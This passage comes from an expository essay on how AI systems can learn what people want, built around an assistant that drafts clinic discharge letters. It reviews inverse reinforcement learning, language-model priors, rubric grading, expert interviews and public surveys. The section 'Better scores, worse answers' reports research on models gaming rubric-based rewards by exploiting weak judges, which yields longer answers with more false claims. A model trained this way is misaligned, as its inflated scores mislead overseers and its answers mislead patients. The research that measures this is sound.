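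The clinician's table would include every edit she would ever make. Suppose she leaves out the warning about blood thinners on Friday afternoons. She may be tired, or she may know that a nurse phones those patients on Saturdays. The table would also include her answer if someone asked why. But that answer is more behaviour, and she may get careless on Fridays without noticing.

If the assistant only had to write letters as she does, it could copy the table, including the entries for tired Fridays. To do better, it has to know which entries to change. Christiano's central point is that a model of the person's mistakes determines which parts of her behaviour the assistant should keep and which it should discard.

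Making a model's predictions more accurate, the usual way to improve it, doesn't help here, because a perfect prediction of the clinician's behaviour includes her mistakes without marking them. Christiano doubts that describing how people depart from the rational pursuit of fixed goals would be any easier than describing their behaviour completely. He also suspects that cognitive scientists might eventually conclude that the question has no well-defined answer. If the clinician has never decided how much detail frightens a patient unnecessarily, there may be no hidden weight for a model to infer.

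### Wrong assumptions about the person

IRL methods get around the impossibility result by assuming a particular model of the person, which can be wrong in several ways. It may include options that she didn't have. If the clinic's software offers only three templates, she may use the least bad one, and a system that models her as free to write anything will infer that she likes it.

The model may also assume she knows something she doesn't. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of people who don't apply for financial support because they don't know they are eligible. An observer who assumes they do know will mistake this for a lack of interest.

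Long-term plans are particularly easy to misread. Suppose a junior doctor spends 99 evenings copying test results into a spreadsheet so that she can finish a study on the hundredth. A model in which she simply enjoys copying correctly predicts 99 of the 100 evenings. A model that includes the plan but gets a few steps wrong may be less accurate. Choosing the more accurate model would then mean choosing the wrong goal, and an assistant that acted on that goal might keep giving her results to copy after she had finished the study.

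Correcting for the wrong bias can also lead to mistakes. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who expects a paper to take two weeks, starts a month early and still misses the deadline. The likely explanation is that people underestimate how long tasks take. But a system that assumed the student overvalued immediate pleasure might infer that he enjoyed the late nights of writing, and delete the draft so that he could write it again.

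Skalse and Abate developed a general test for which errors in the system's model of a person's behaviour are harmless. Provided the model would recover a good enough reward if it were correct, an error is harmless exactly when the person's real behaviour matches what the model would have predicted for an equivalent reward. Two rewards can count as equivalent if they have the same optimal policies or, more strictly, if they rank all policies in the same order.

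By this test, a wrong β can be harmless. Choices fix only the product of β and the reward, so a system that assumes half the clinician's true β learns rewards that are twice too large. This changes no rankings as long as her β is the same in all choices. A strong default is more dangerous. Suppose the software preselects the technical template, and hurried clinicians leave it in place 8 times out of 10 although they think the plain one is better. The noisily rational model predicts this behaviour only for people who prefer the technical template, so the system learns the reverse of what they want.

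The test shows whether an error in the model is harmless, but not how wrong the inferred reward could be when the model is slightly wrong. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved an alarming result and a reassuring one about this question in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They measured the error in the model by the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and the error in the reward by the squared distance between the true and inferred weights.

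The alarming result applies when actions are continuous, like the angle of a steering wheel. For any assumed model and any set of demonstrations, a person could behave almost exactly as the model predicts in every state and still have true weights very far from the inferred ones, with a squared error more than half the largest possible. The proof changes the person's probabilities only at the exact actions in the demonstrations. Such a person would steer at 14.2 degrees unusually often but hardly ever at 14.1 or 14.3. Hong and colleagues point out that nobody is likely to behave like that.

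For the reassuring result, they assumed that behaviour responds smoothly to the weights, in a sense called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding should never make her switch to vanilla. On average, the error then has a limit:

average squared error in the weights ≤ (2/c) × average error in the model

The number c measures how strongly the assumption holds. A better model of the person now guarantees a lower ceiling on the error, but that ceiling can still be very high. When the person has false beliefs about how the world works, the formula for the model's error includes the factor 1/(1 − γ)², which is 10,000 for γ = 0.99. Hong and colleagues also found a simple navigation problem in which the smoothness assumption fails.

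In simulations by Hong and colleagues, small errors in the model led only to small errors in the reward. They also recorded 10 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft down to a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The team trained a program to imitate the players and treated it as the true human policy. As they gradually mixed this policy into a model of near-perfect play, the inferred reward became steadily more accurate, with no sudden large errors. This is encouraging, but the system only had to infer one number, the position of the landing pad. The experiment also avoided the identifiability problem, since the team assumed that the data determined a single answer.

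### Learning how people go wrong

A correct model of a person's bias can make her behaviour more informative than a rational person's. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, give an example with a dangerous hole and two rewards of different sizes. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so her choice gives no information about the rewards. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so an observer who knows that she is an optimist learns which one she prefers.

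Usually the observer doesn't know the bias, so Shah and colleagues tried to learn it from data. They trained a neural network to act as the planner, turning a map and a reward function into a policy. They then searched for the rewards that would make the network reproduce the observed behaviour. The demonstrators were 12 simulated agents on 14-by-14 grids, each with seven squares that held rewards or penalties. Some agents planned perfectly. Others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or easily tempted by nearby rewards, and half of the 12 also made random errors.

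The team tried two ways around the impossibility result. In the first, the system was given the true rewards for 7,000 of the 8,000 demonstrations, used them to learn how the demonstrator plans, and then inferred the rewards for the rest. In the second, the system was given no rewards, but the network started out imitating a perfect planner and then adjusted to the demonstrator. The table shows what share of the maximum possible reward a perfect planner earned using the inferred rewards.

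| Method | Average of all 12 | Perfect demonstrator | Overconfident | Noisily rational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network assumes perfect planning | 67.0% | 87.3% | 87.5% | 8.5% |
| Network assumes noisy rationality | 79.7% | 73.9% | 70.7% | 90.7% |
| Network learns planner, some rewards known | 89.5% | 86.9% | 82.1% | 91.4% |
| Network learns planner, near-perfect start | 86.4% | 88.5% | 86.7% | 91.3% |
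| Network learns planner, no such start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Exact planning formula, no network | 71.9% | 98.1% | 97.5% | 8.7% |

Learning the planner did better on average than assuming one. But an exact formula for near-perfect planning beat both learning methods on all six demonstrators that made no random errors, including the five biased ones. The neural network was an approximate planner, and for these demonstrators the approximation hurt performance more than learning the bias helped. Shah and colleagues concluded that systems would need a middle way between learning everything from data and using what psychologists already know about biases. Their network is now old, and learning might do better with a better one.

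The version without the near-perfect start inferred almost worthless rewards, as one would expect from Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem, but it was the best at predicting behaviour. When the team moved the walls but kept the rewards, it predicted 72.4% of the perfect demonstrator's actions, compared with 63.6% for the version with the near-perfect start. Anyone choosing a method by its predictions would therefore have picked one that had learned almost nothing useful about the goal.

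Shah later said in an interview with Daniel Filan that he mostly agreed with a case for keeping the noisily rational model, which is that it meets the need to give every action a decent probability and better actions a higher one. He still expected it to infer the wrong reward when people make systematic mistakes, because it would have to treat each repeated mistake as something they wanted.

To account for what a person has noticed, Rane and colleagues' method infers the person's reward together with their *construal*, or simplified picture of the task. In their test, a simulated person walks through a maze to a pink or a yellow goal. The walls have notches that people can walk through, but some people don't notice them and treat the whole wall as solid. In the hardest case, the person prefers pink but doesn't notice the notches. She can reach pink without them in only one of three mazes,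 so she usually goes to yellow. Standard IRL inferred with high confidence that she preferred yellow, while the new method correctly inferred that she preferred pink and hadn't noticed the notches.

The team also showed the same routes to 100 people. In the hardest case, 70% correctly inferred the preference, compared with 98% or 99% in the other three. These judgements correlated more closely with the new method's results (0.97) than with those of standard IRL (0.76), although four cases provide only weak evidence. The team also helped participants by telling them that walkers might overlook the notches and that everyone takes their preferred goal if they think they can reach it. The new method likewise had advance information about which feature someone might miss. In a clinic, the assistant would have to discover that a doctor never scrolls down to the allergy field.

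People may also still be finding out what they like. A new clinician might try several letter styles before settling on one, and a system that treated her choices in the first month as expert behaviour would misjudge her preferences. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) proved what an observer can learn in such cases under two assumptions about the learner.

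If an observer knows only that a clinician's average loss from poor choices shrinks towards zero, it can do nearly as well as she does by recommending whatever she chose last. But it can't learn how she ranks the other options. If she always uses template A, for example, she may like only A or like all the templates equally.

If she is noisily rational and her estimates approach her true preferences quickly enough, the observer can learn more. Suppose she uses three templates 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, and β = 1. The gap between her rewards for the top two is ln(0.6/0.3) ≈ 0.69, and the gap between the lower two is ln(0.3/0.1) ≈ 1.10. Her early experiments distort these figures, but less so as she makes more choices. The guarantee is weaker when she rarely chooses some options, and it requires the observer to know β. Abdel Sadek and colleagues offer proofs but no experiments, and they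 acknowledge that their noisily rational learner doesn't capture the limits of human reasoning.

### Where the missing assumptions could come from

One objection is that people infer each other's goals every day. A nurse who sees a doctor reach for the wrong patient's folder hands over the right one without considering whether the doctor secretly wanted the mistake. Mindermann and Armstrong reply that their theorem applies to people too. People succeed because they share assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. The problem is therefore solvable in practice, but a machine would need similar assumptions as well as observations of behaviour.

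People only partly share these assumptions. Mindermann and Armstrong cite a study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In another study, people disagreed about which choice between gambles was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A hospital doctor and a family doctor might disagree about whether a colleague's very short letter shows good judgement or haste.

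In a narrow task, even weak assumptions may be enough. Christiano accepts that IRL can work where people behave roughly rationally and a simple model of their errors is roughly right. He expects it to work for driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city or running a company. The taxi drivers in Pittsburgh fit Christiano's conditions, since they rarely mean to arrive late. Shah and colleagues' results also support this view. Starting the network close to perfect planning raised the average score from 2.6% to 86.4%, although most of their simulated demonstrators really were close to perfect. An assistant could probably learn the preferred order of sections in discharge letters this way. It would be harder to learn how much to tell a frail patient about an unlikely complication, because doctors may repeatedly err in the same direction.

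Language models could supply the missing assumptions for a much wider range of tasks. They are trained on novels, complaints, advice columns and case reports, in which people often explain what others wanted and where they went wrong, so they can suggest a sensible goal from a description of behaviour and its context. For example, a chess champion who plays a weak move in a match for a large prize has probably blundered, but if he plays the same move against his young daughter, he may be trying to let her win. An IRL method given only the board cannot distinguish the two cases.

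This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the assumptions come from the people who wrote the text. The model also picks up their prejudices and disagreements, and it may use a rule of thumb where it doesn't apply. GRACE's phone-timer program contained such assumptions, but a person could find them in the code. An assumption about why a doctor left out a warning would be harder to spot.

A language model's interpretation also depends on how someone describes the behaviour. "She deleted the table" suggests she made a choice, but "the table didn't fit on the page" doesn't, so whoever turns the clinic's records into words has already done part of the interpreting. Words such as "wellbeing" also have no settled meaning in unfamiliar situations, so a system that pursued "wellbeing" there might gradually move away from what people meant by it. Evaluators can compare the model's interpretation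 with the doctor's own explanation or her colleagues' opinions, but she may be wrong about her reasons, and her colleagues are also guessing.

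## What can a system learn by reading about expert practice?

A language model can guess at a doctor's reasons because it has read a lot about what doctors do and why. It would learn much less about those reasons by watching doctors work. The clinic manager's edits can't point the assistant to a goal it has never considered, such as avoiding complaints from patients' lawyers, but published complaints and hospital guidance would suggest that goal and many others.

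Reading also helps an assistant decide which features of a letter matter. Two letters can differ in thousands of ways, from the font to the order of the medicines, and almost any of these differences could explain three edits. *Masked IRL* (2025) addresses the same problem in robotics. A language model reads the instruction and marks which parts of the robot's situation are relevant. Training then discourages any reward function whose output changes when only the irrelevant parts change. On a robot arm, the method needed up to 4.7 times fewer demonstrations than earlier methods that also used language.

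Some professional standards rarely show up in behaviour because everyone already meets them. The manager will never correct a letter that names the wrong patient if none of her staff would write one. Texts can also supply reasons that past letters don't reveal. Suppose a hospital tells its doctors to explain why they stopped a medicine, so that the family doctor doesn't restart it. An assistant that has read this can also include the explanation in a phone message to the family doctor.

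### Reading as a prior

A language model's prior for what "better" means comes mostly from reading. This prior is normally hidden inside the model, where it can change without anyone noticing. When Yang and colleagues moved prompts from the May 2024 version of GPT-4o to the August version, the August version was 48% less likely to write skimmable text without being asked.

Developers can also ask for the prior openly. Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026), in *Agentic-Priors*, had a language model state a new user's trade-offs in everyday units, such as how many Swiss francs a traveller would pay to save an hour. A formula turns the answers into weights for a noisily rational model. If one franc of cost counts as −1, then

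weight on one minute of travel = −(francs per hour) / 60

so a traveller who would pay 30 francs to save an hour loses 0.5 for every extra minute. These weights form the system's prior. For discharge letters, the question could be how many extra lines the manager would accept for a clear explanation of a new medicine.

The team tested this on seven sets of choices about travel, cars, beer and credit cards. Before the system had seen any of a person's choices, the language model's prior predicted them 5 to 40 percentage points more accurately than an uninformed prior. The largest gain, on trips in London, slightly overstates the language model's advantage, because the uninformed prior was right only 21.6% of the time, worse than guessing at random among four kinds of transport. The language model's prior was right 61.9% of the time.

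On most of the datasets, the prior helped almost as much when the model had no information about the person. Its value came mainly from information about the task, so an assistant would probably learn more about discharge letters this way than about this particular manager. A small survey could replace the prior, which was as useful as surveying about 6 to 40 people by a measure that penalises confident mistakes, and about six at most by plain accuracy, except for beer. On three datasets, the empty prior caught up in accuracy after a single observed choice.

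The model was also far too confident. When Arcanjo and colleagues prompted it for a plausible range for each trade-off, they had to widen the ranges about 16-fold before the system could learn properly from people's choices. An assistant that used such ranges without widening them would keep its first estimate of what makes a good letter even after many edits that contradicted it. The main model was Qwen3-32B, which is small, and a frontier model might estimate its uncertainty better.

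An assistant can sharpen its prior by looking up the guidance the clinic has adopted. If the guidance requires letters to give a reason for every stopped medicine and the name of someone to call, the assistant can rule out any version of "shorter" that drops either. It still won't know whether the manager wants an extra half page of explanation, because many different letters would comply.

### Turning expert knowledge into a score

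Experts can also write a *rubric*, a list of criteria for a good answer, and let a machine grade answers against it. The best-known medical example is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians across 60 countries and that it covers 5,000 conversations about health. The physicians wrote about 48,000 criteria, most of which apply to only one conversation each.

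A language model grader receives the conversation, the answer and a criterion, and judges whether the answer meets the criterion. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used this procedure to grade the medical summaries at the top of Google's search results, with a separate request to GPT-4.1 for each of 41,180 criteria. About 70% of the criteria described something the summary should contain, and the rest described something it should avoid. The score is the number of points earned divided by the number available.

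Physicians often disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians, usually two per case, and found a split in 22.5% of cases. In HealthBench's own analysis, physicians agreed with each other 55% to 75% of the time, and their agreement with the grading model fell in the same range. The identity of the physician explained only 2.4% of the variation in judgements, so differences in strictness were not the main cause. Missing context or ambiguous phrasing more than doubled the odds of a split, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Graders of discharge letters might therefore agree more if they knew whether the patient lived alone, although missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

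Experts who checked rubric items for *RAR^2* (2026) judged 13% to 15% of them inapplicable to the answer being graded. A grader that can only answer yes or no has to mark those items anyway.

The same scores can train a model. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, started with about 20,000 medical questions and as many scientific ones, each with a reference answer. For each question, a language model read the reference answer and wrote a rubric, with seven or eight criteria on average. The model in training then wrote 16 answers, and a judge model, GPT-4o-mini, scored each of them. Training made the high-scoring answers more likely and the low-scoring ones less likely, and the cycle began again with new questions. In the simplest version, the reward is

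reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all the criteria

One question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a man with dangerously acidic blood over the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer is about 150, because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. The rubric has two essential criteria, using the formula and recommending the safe dose, which weigh 1 each. Three important criteria weigh 0.7 each, an optional one weighs 0.3, and mentioning the risk of overcorrection weighs 0.9, for a total of 5.3. An answer that recommends all 780 units, about five times the safe dose, can still earn 1 for the formula and 0.7 for using the patient's data correctly, which is 32% of the total. Another important criterion requires the steps of the calculation and then the adjusted dose. If the judge overlooks the missing adjustment, the score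 rises to 45%.

In a second experiment, Gunjal and colleagues trained a small model on 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested it on 1,000 others.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Copying expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge gives a mark out of 10 | 23.9% |
| Judge gives a mark out of 10 after seeing a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
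| Rubric by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubric by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |

Learning from criteria worked much better than copying the experts' answers. The last three rows also come closest to testing whether expert text improves a model's idea of a good answer. The model's rubrics were about as useful as the physicians' when the model had a good answer to work from, and less useful when it relied on what it already knew. A fixed list of general criteria, such as "the response is concise", did worse than rubrics written for each question.

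In two other sources, expert rubrics did better than those a model wrote unaided. In *RubricBench* (2026), two people chose the better of two answers in 100 cases. They were right 92% of the time with human-written rubrics and 61% with a model's, where guessing would give 50%. *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* (2026) found that when the model had no reference solution, its rubrics had so far fallen short of expert ones. For the discharge letters, an assistant would do well to ask for a few letters that the clinic's best writers are proud of before drafting any criteria.

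### Better scores, worse answers

In their main experiment, Gunjal and colleagues reported a relative improvement of up to 31% on HealthBench over training on the judge's plain marks, and 7% on a multiple-choice science test. But GPT-4o-mini judged the HealthBench answers both in training and in the final test, so a model that had learned to exploit the judge's mistakes would have scored higher even if its medical answers were no better.

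Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, including Gunjal, later studied this problem in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained models using either GPT-4o-mini or a stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B, as the judge. Every 25 training steps, they measured how many of the criteria the judge had newly marked as met were unanimously rejected by a panel of three frontier models. In medicine, the share rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training with GPT-4o-mini, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger judge. The most common mistake, about a third of the total, was to accept an answer that met only one part of a criterion with several parts, as in the bicarbonate example.

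Training against GPT-4o-mini raised the model's HealthBench score for 200 steps, but the score then lost a quarter of that gain. This suggests that part of the earlier improvement was real.

A good judge doesn't solve the problem if the rubric leaves things out. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three frontier models compare the answers of the medical model trained against the stronger judge with those it gave before training. They picked the trained model's answer on 85.8% of questions when given the rubric, but the untrained model's answer on 78.4% when not given it. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

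The likely reason is that 90.2% of the weight in these rubrics rewarded answers for containing something. Listing what an answer should include is much easier than listing all the ways it could mislead or ramble. During training, the model met more of the criteria for what to include (up from 27.6% to 42.5%) and slightly fewer of the criteria for what to avoid. Its answers grew longer and contained more false claims. An assistant trained to write discharge letters using a list of 20 required items could likewise learn to write four-page letters that people don't finish reading.

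This evidence also has weaknesses. The judges without a rubric were also language models, Mahmoud and colleagues trained each combination only once, and they didn't test whether rebalancing the rubric would help. Gunjal and colleagues had found that removing the criteria about mistakes to avoid didn't change the score, perhaps because the model that wrote them was bad at predicting mistakes. Physicians may be better at that, and HealthBench gives these criteria more weight, though still only 22.5%.

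Developers can watch for some of this during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes having a stronger judge from another model family regrade answers every 20 steps, and treating a growing gap between the two judges' grades as a warning. But both judges use the same rubric, so this check won't reveal a criterion missing from it.

### Standards that don't fit the user

A standard that is sound in general can still be wrong for the person who asked. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) estimated users' preferences from their choices between pairs of answers. For most features of an answer, many users had the opposite preference from the average. The standard deviation was larger than the average, so if preferences follow a bell curve, at least one user in six had the opposite preference. Even accuracy, as scored by a judge model, made no difference to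 16% of users. A clinic should still send those users accurate letters, but it has less reason to impose the average preference for headings or length.

The text a model has read may also fit one group better than another. Arcanjo and colleagues used the same car survey in the United States and China. The language model's prior did better than the empty prior for American buyers but worse for Chinese buyers, on the measure that penalises confident mistakes.

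Written standards also go out of date, and they tend to describe practice at its best. Guidance written before the clinic had a shared records system may call for a full table of results that the family doctor can now look up. A model letter may take 40 minutes to write when the clinician has ten. She then has to decide what to drop, and a guideline written for someone with time to include everything won't help an assistant predict her choice.

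### What experts leave out

Rubrics and guidelines can contain only what experts can put into words. With long practice, people carry out many steps without conscious attention and can no longer describe them. Researchers try to recover these steps with cognitive task analysis, structured interviews in which they ask an expert what she does and decides at each point. Much of the evidence comes from Richard Clark, David Feldon and their colleagues.

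Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008), in *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, filmed three surgeons teaching a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera. They told the surgeons to think aloud and be as thorough as possible, and afterwards let them add anything they had missed. An interviewer then went through each video with the surgeon and asked about the decisions in it. The team used the interviews to list the procedure's 26 steps and its decision points, then checked how many of each the surgeons had covered while teaching.

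| Surgeon | Steps mentioned | Steps with an explanation of how to do them | Decision points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 61% | 50% | 43% |
| B | 46% | 30% | 25% |
| C | 50% | 26% | 38% |

All three surgeons had a reputation in their department as outstanding teachers. However, the lists came from these same three surgeons, and a single researcher did the analysis.

*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) compared how three experts taught a procedure that opens an emergency airway through the neck against a reference list created with the help of three other surgeons. When teaching on film, the experts left out 71% of the background knowledge, 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions. In later interviews, they described 44% of the steps unprompted and 66% with prompting, so about a third of the steps were still missing after careful questions.

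Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012), in *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, asked ten trauma surgeons how to insert a temporary tube into a damaged artery in the thigh. Those who described it from memory omitted nearly 70% of the necessary decisions. A structured interview produced a far more complete account, but only one surgeon was interviewed this way.

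*Using cognitive task analysis to capture expert knowledge and skills* (Yates, Feldon and Clark), which describes a training course, gives 70% as a general figure for the share of decisions that experts omit. The three surgical studies roughly agree, but they cover fewer than 20 surgeons and three manual procedures. A doctor writing a letter already works in words, so she might be able to explain more of what she does. But *Do psychology researchers tell it like it is?* (Feldon, 2010) found that researchers' explanations of how they designed experiments and analysed data were also largely inaccurate, and more often so when the thinking was abstract.

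A language model trained on every surgical textbook has mostly seen what surgeons were able to put into words. The missing knowledge matters in practice, and Clark (2014), in *Cognitive task analysis for expert-based instruction in healthcare*, reports that students learned 45% more on average from teaching based on cognitive task analysis interviews than from teaching based on the usual ways of analysing a task.

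Observation can fill some of these gaps. A camera records the actions that a surgeon forgets to mention, and a log of edits might show that one doctor always moves the blood thinner to the top of the letter when the patient lives alone. She may never have put that rule into words, and it is the kind of conditional requirement that models are bad at guessing. Decisions are harder to observe. One item on the colonoscopy list is to judge how hard to push without causing harm. The video shows the surgeon stop pushing, but not what she felt or how close she thought she was to the limit. The interviewers learned about such decisions by pausing the recording at particular moments and asking about them. An assistant could similarly show the doctor two of her edits and ask why she moved the blood thinner in one letter but not the other.

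## What do surveys of stakeholders add, and what if people act otherwise?

Asking a doctor about her edits shows how she thinks, but patients and family doctors never edit the letters, so the clinic's records contain little evidence of what they want. A survey may be the only practical way to find out. Surveys can also collect people's reasons and their views on situations that have not arisen.

Asking people for their reasons helps because one choice can have many explanations. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user tells a chatbot, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" Two replies both ask politely what this means. The person who compared them slightly preferred the longer one, which names the two words the chatbot can't interpret. The person wrote that the shorter reply seemed dismissive because it asked the user to rephrase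 the message in English. Without that explanation, an observer might infer a taste for detail, and a system that learned from such choices might start writing longer replies.

Choices also reveal little about problems people rarely face. Bell and colleagues searched two datasets for keywords. When people explained why they preferred one chatbot answer to another, 0.7% of the explanations mentioned fairness and 2.5% mentioned safety. When people in a different study described the values they wanted AI to follow, before talking to any model, the figures were 11.5% and 10.7%. Current models rarely produce anything vile, so users have few chances to reject it. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) makes the same point about emergencies, which are rare but can matter a lot. The clinic manager may never have edited a letter for a patient who can't read, but a survey could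 include a question about what such patients need.

Bell and colleagues then wrote two constitutions, which are lists of principles that developers use to train a model. They inferred one from people's choices alone and based the other on people's reasons and stated values. Of 51 people who compared the two as wholes, 41 preferred the second for their own use. The comparison can't show whether the reasons or the stated values made the difference. The second constitution lost its advantage when 50 other people rated the principles one at a time.

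### Asking the public to write the rules

Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, trained what they believe was the first language model to follow principles from a public survey. They recruited 1,002 US adults who matched the population by age, gender, income and region, but left out people unfamiliar with generative AI. On Polis, an online platform for public discussion, participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements about how a chatbot should behave. After 30 votes, they could add their own statements. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The team kept 275 statements after removing duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and requests that training couldn't meet, such as reporting crimes.

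To choose among these, the team sorted participants into two opinion groups by their voting patterns and gave each statement a score:

score = share of group 1 that agrees × share of group 2 that agrees

Suppose 95% of one group and 40% of the other agree with a statement. If the first group is twice as large, 77% of all participants agree, but the score is only 0.38. The team kept statements that scored above about 0.72. They chose this cut-off because it gave the public's constitution 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own. The cut-off is a fair example of what *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) describes as simple and ad hoc methods of collecting and combining stakeholders' preferences.

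About half of the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's version put more emphasis on impartiality and on accessibility for people with disabilities. Huang and colleagues then trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The two models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics. The public's model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions in a test of stereotypes. When the team asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained the evidence, while the other model refused to answer. The public's model also matched the opinions of every US political group slightly less well, probably because it more often declined to give an opinion.

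Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its constitution. They also did not ask participants how to trade one principle against another, and left that to the model. This is a serious gap for vague tasks, because the instruction often leaves open trade-offs such as clarity against completeness.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is a kind of majority rule, in which the principles most participants chose also bind users who disagree. The scoring formula partly addresses this, because a large group can't simply outvote a small one. But it protects only the groups the software finds, so a statement can still score 0.90 if 5% of people in each group strongly object to it.

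OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Each participant read 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four answers to each and explained the rankings. A model ranked the same answers according to OpenAI's Model Spec, and participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. That figure may overstate their agreement with the Spec, because the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how it interpreted the Spec. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories.

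OpenAI adopted some of the changes that the survey results suggested and postponed or rejected others. It did not show participants the final proposals, so they could not correct any misreading of their views. Participants had also judged each answer in isolation, so someone who wanted the model to write erotica, for example, did not have to consider children's safety.

A follow-up, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), published the criteria these participants wrote and rated. The full version has about 15 criteria per prompt, including ones that conflict. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion is to avoid religious commentary and another is to provide Islamic context. A condensed version keeps at most four compatible criteria per prompt, and Hitzig and colleagues warn that it often reflects the dominant views.

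They tested both versions on new answers with 982 people. A given person preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60% of the time, while the scores matched the crowd's combined ranking on about 75% of comparisons. A combined ranking is easier to predict partly because combining cancels out careless answers, but it also cancels out genuine disagreements. A model that predicts the crowd's ranking well could still be wrong about nearly four in ten comparisons made by individuals.

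### When patients and doctors want different letters

Suppose the clinic surveys patients and family doctors about three sample letters. Patients want to know what to take and whom to call, in words they understand. Doctors want doses, test results and the reason for each change. The ratings below, out of 10, are invented.

| Letter | Patients | Family doctors | Average of the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|
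| Half a page, plain | 9 | 2 | 5.5 |
| Two and a half pages, technical | 1 | 9 | 5.0 |
| A page and a half, mixed | 4 | 4 | 4.0 |

If the assistant asks each group for its ideal length and takes the average, it will write a page and a half. Neither group likes that letter much, because patients have to find two useful lines among thirty and doctors still have to phone for the test results. If the assistant averages the ratings instead, it will choose the plain letter, which gives doctors almost nothing they need.

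Pooling all the answers can hide the conflict. With 300 patients and 30 doctors in the survey, the plain letter scores 8.4 and looks like a clear favourite over the technical one, which scores 1.7. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, warns of a similar problem inside hospitals. Nurses may learn to focus on the whole patient and speaking up for her, while physicians may focus on diagnosis and treatment, and combined data may not show the difference.

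The reasons behind the ratings suggest that the clinic could do better by sending a plain page to the patient and a technical one to the doctor. The two groups need different information, and the clinic already sends each of them a copy. OpenAI likewise accepts that no single default will satisfy everyone and suggests that future models could have several.

If the clinic's software can send only one version, somebody has to decide whose needs come first. The survey results can inform that decision but can't settle it. A doctor who needs more detail than the letter gives can phone the clinic, but a patient who misreads a dose may end up back in hospital. That is a good argument for sending the plain letter, even if doctors outnumber patients.

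### Why economists look at choices

People do not always act on their survey answers. A *stated preference* is what people say they want, and a *revealed preference* is what their choices suggest they want. Economists have traditionally trusted choices more. Li describes a tradition which holds that a person's wellbeing rises as more of her preferences are satisfied, so satisfied preferences can serve as a proxy for welfare. Choices also require people to give something up. A patient who takes an afternoon off work to collect a printed letter gives stronger evidence that she wants it than one who ticks "very important" on a form.

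In surveys, people often say they would pay more for something than they actually pay when the money is real, which economists call *hypothetical bias*. A meta-analysis by List and Gallet in 2001 found that people overstated their valuations about threefold on average. Murphy and colleagues, who combined 28 studies in 2005, found a median ratio of stated to actual value of only 1.35, with a few studies far higher. The direction of the error is therefore easier to predict than its size, so a clinic couldn't correct for its patients' enthusiasm by dividing their survey answers by a fixed number.

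Gabriel sees practical advantages in revealed preferences, since an AI system can observe behaviour and respond to it in real time. But he doubts they deserve much authority. People choose things that harm them because they lack information, are addicted or care too little about the future. They also have preferences about how others should live, and some of these are malicious.

He also cites the economist Amartya Sen's warning that people who have had few opportunities may come to accept deprivation and want less. A patient who has received unreadable letters for twenty years may no longer try to read them. She may also tell the clinic that she is satisfied, so the problem affects surveys as much as behaviour. The clinic would learn more if it showed her a clear letter before asking.

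The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a compromise that judges welfare by people's choices but relies only on the consistent ones. Roughly, option A counts as better than option B if the person never picks B when both are available. Suppose a clinician includes the laboratory table whenever the software preselects it and omits it whenever the software doesn't. By this test, her choices don't show whether she likes the table.

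Bernheim and Rangel would also discard choices that a person made while misunderstanding her situation. For example, American visitors to Britain sometimes look left, step into the road and get hit by a car coming from the right, but nobody concludes that they wanted to be hit. An observer can discard such a choice, however, only if he knows from other evidence that the person misjudged the traffic.

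### What people say and what they click

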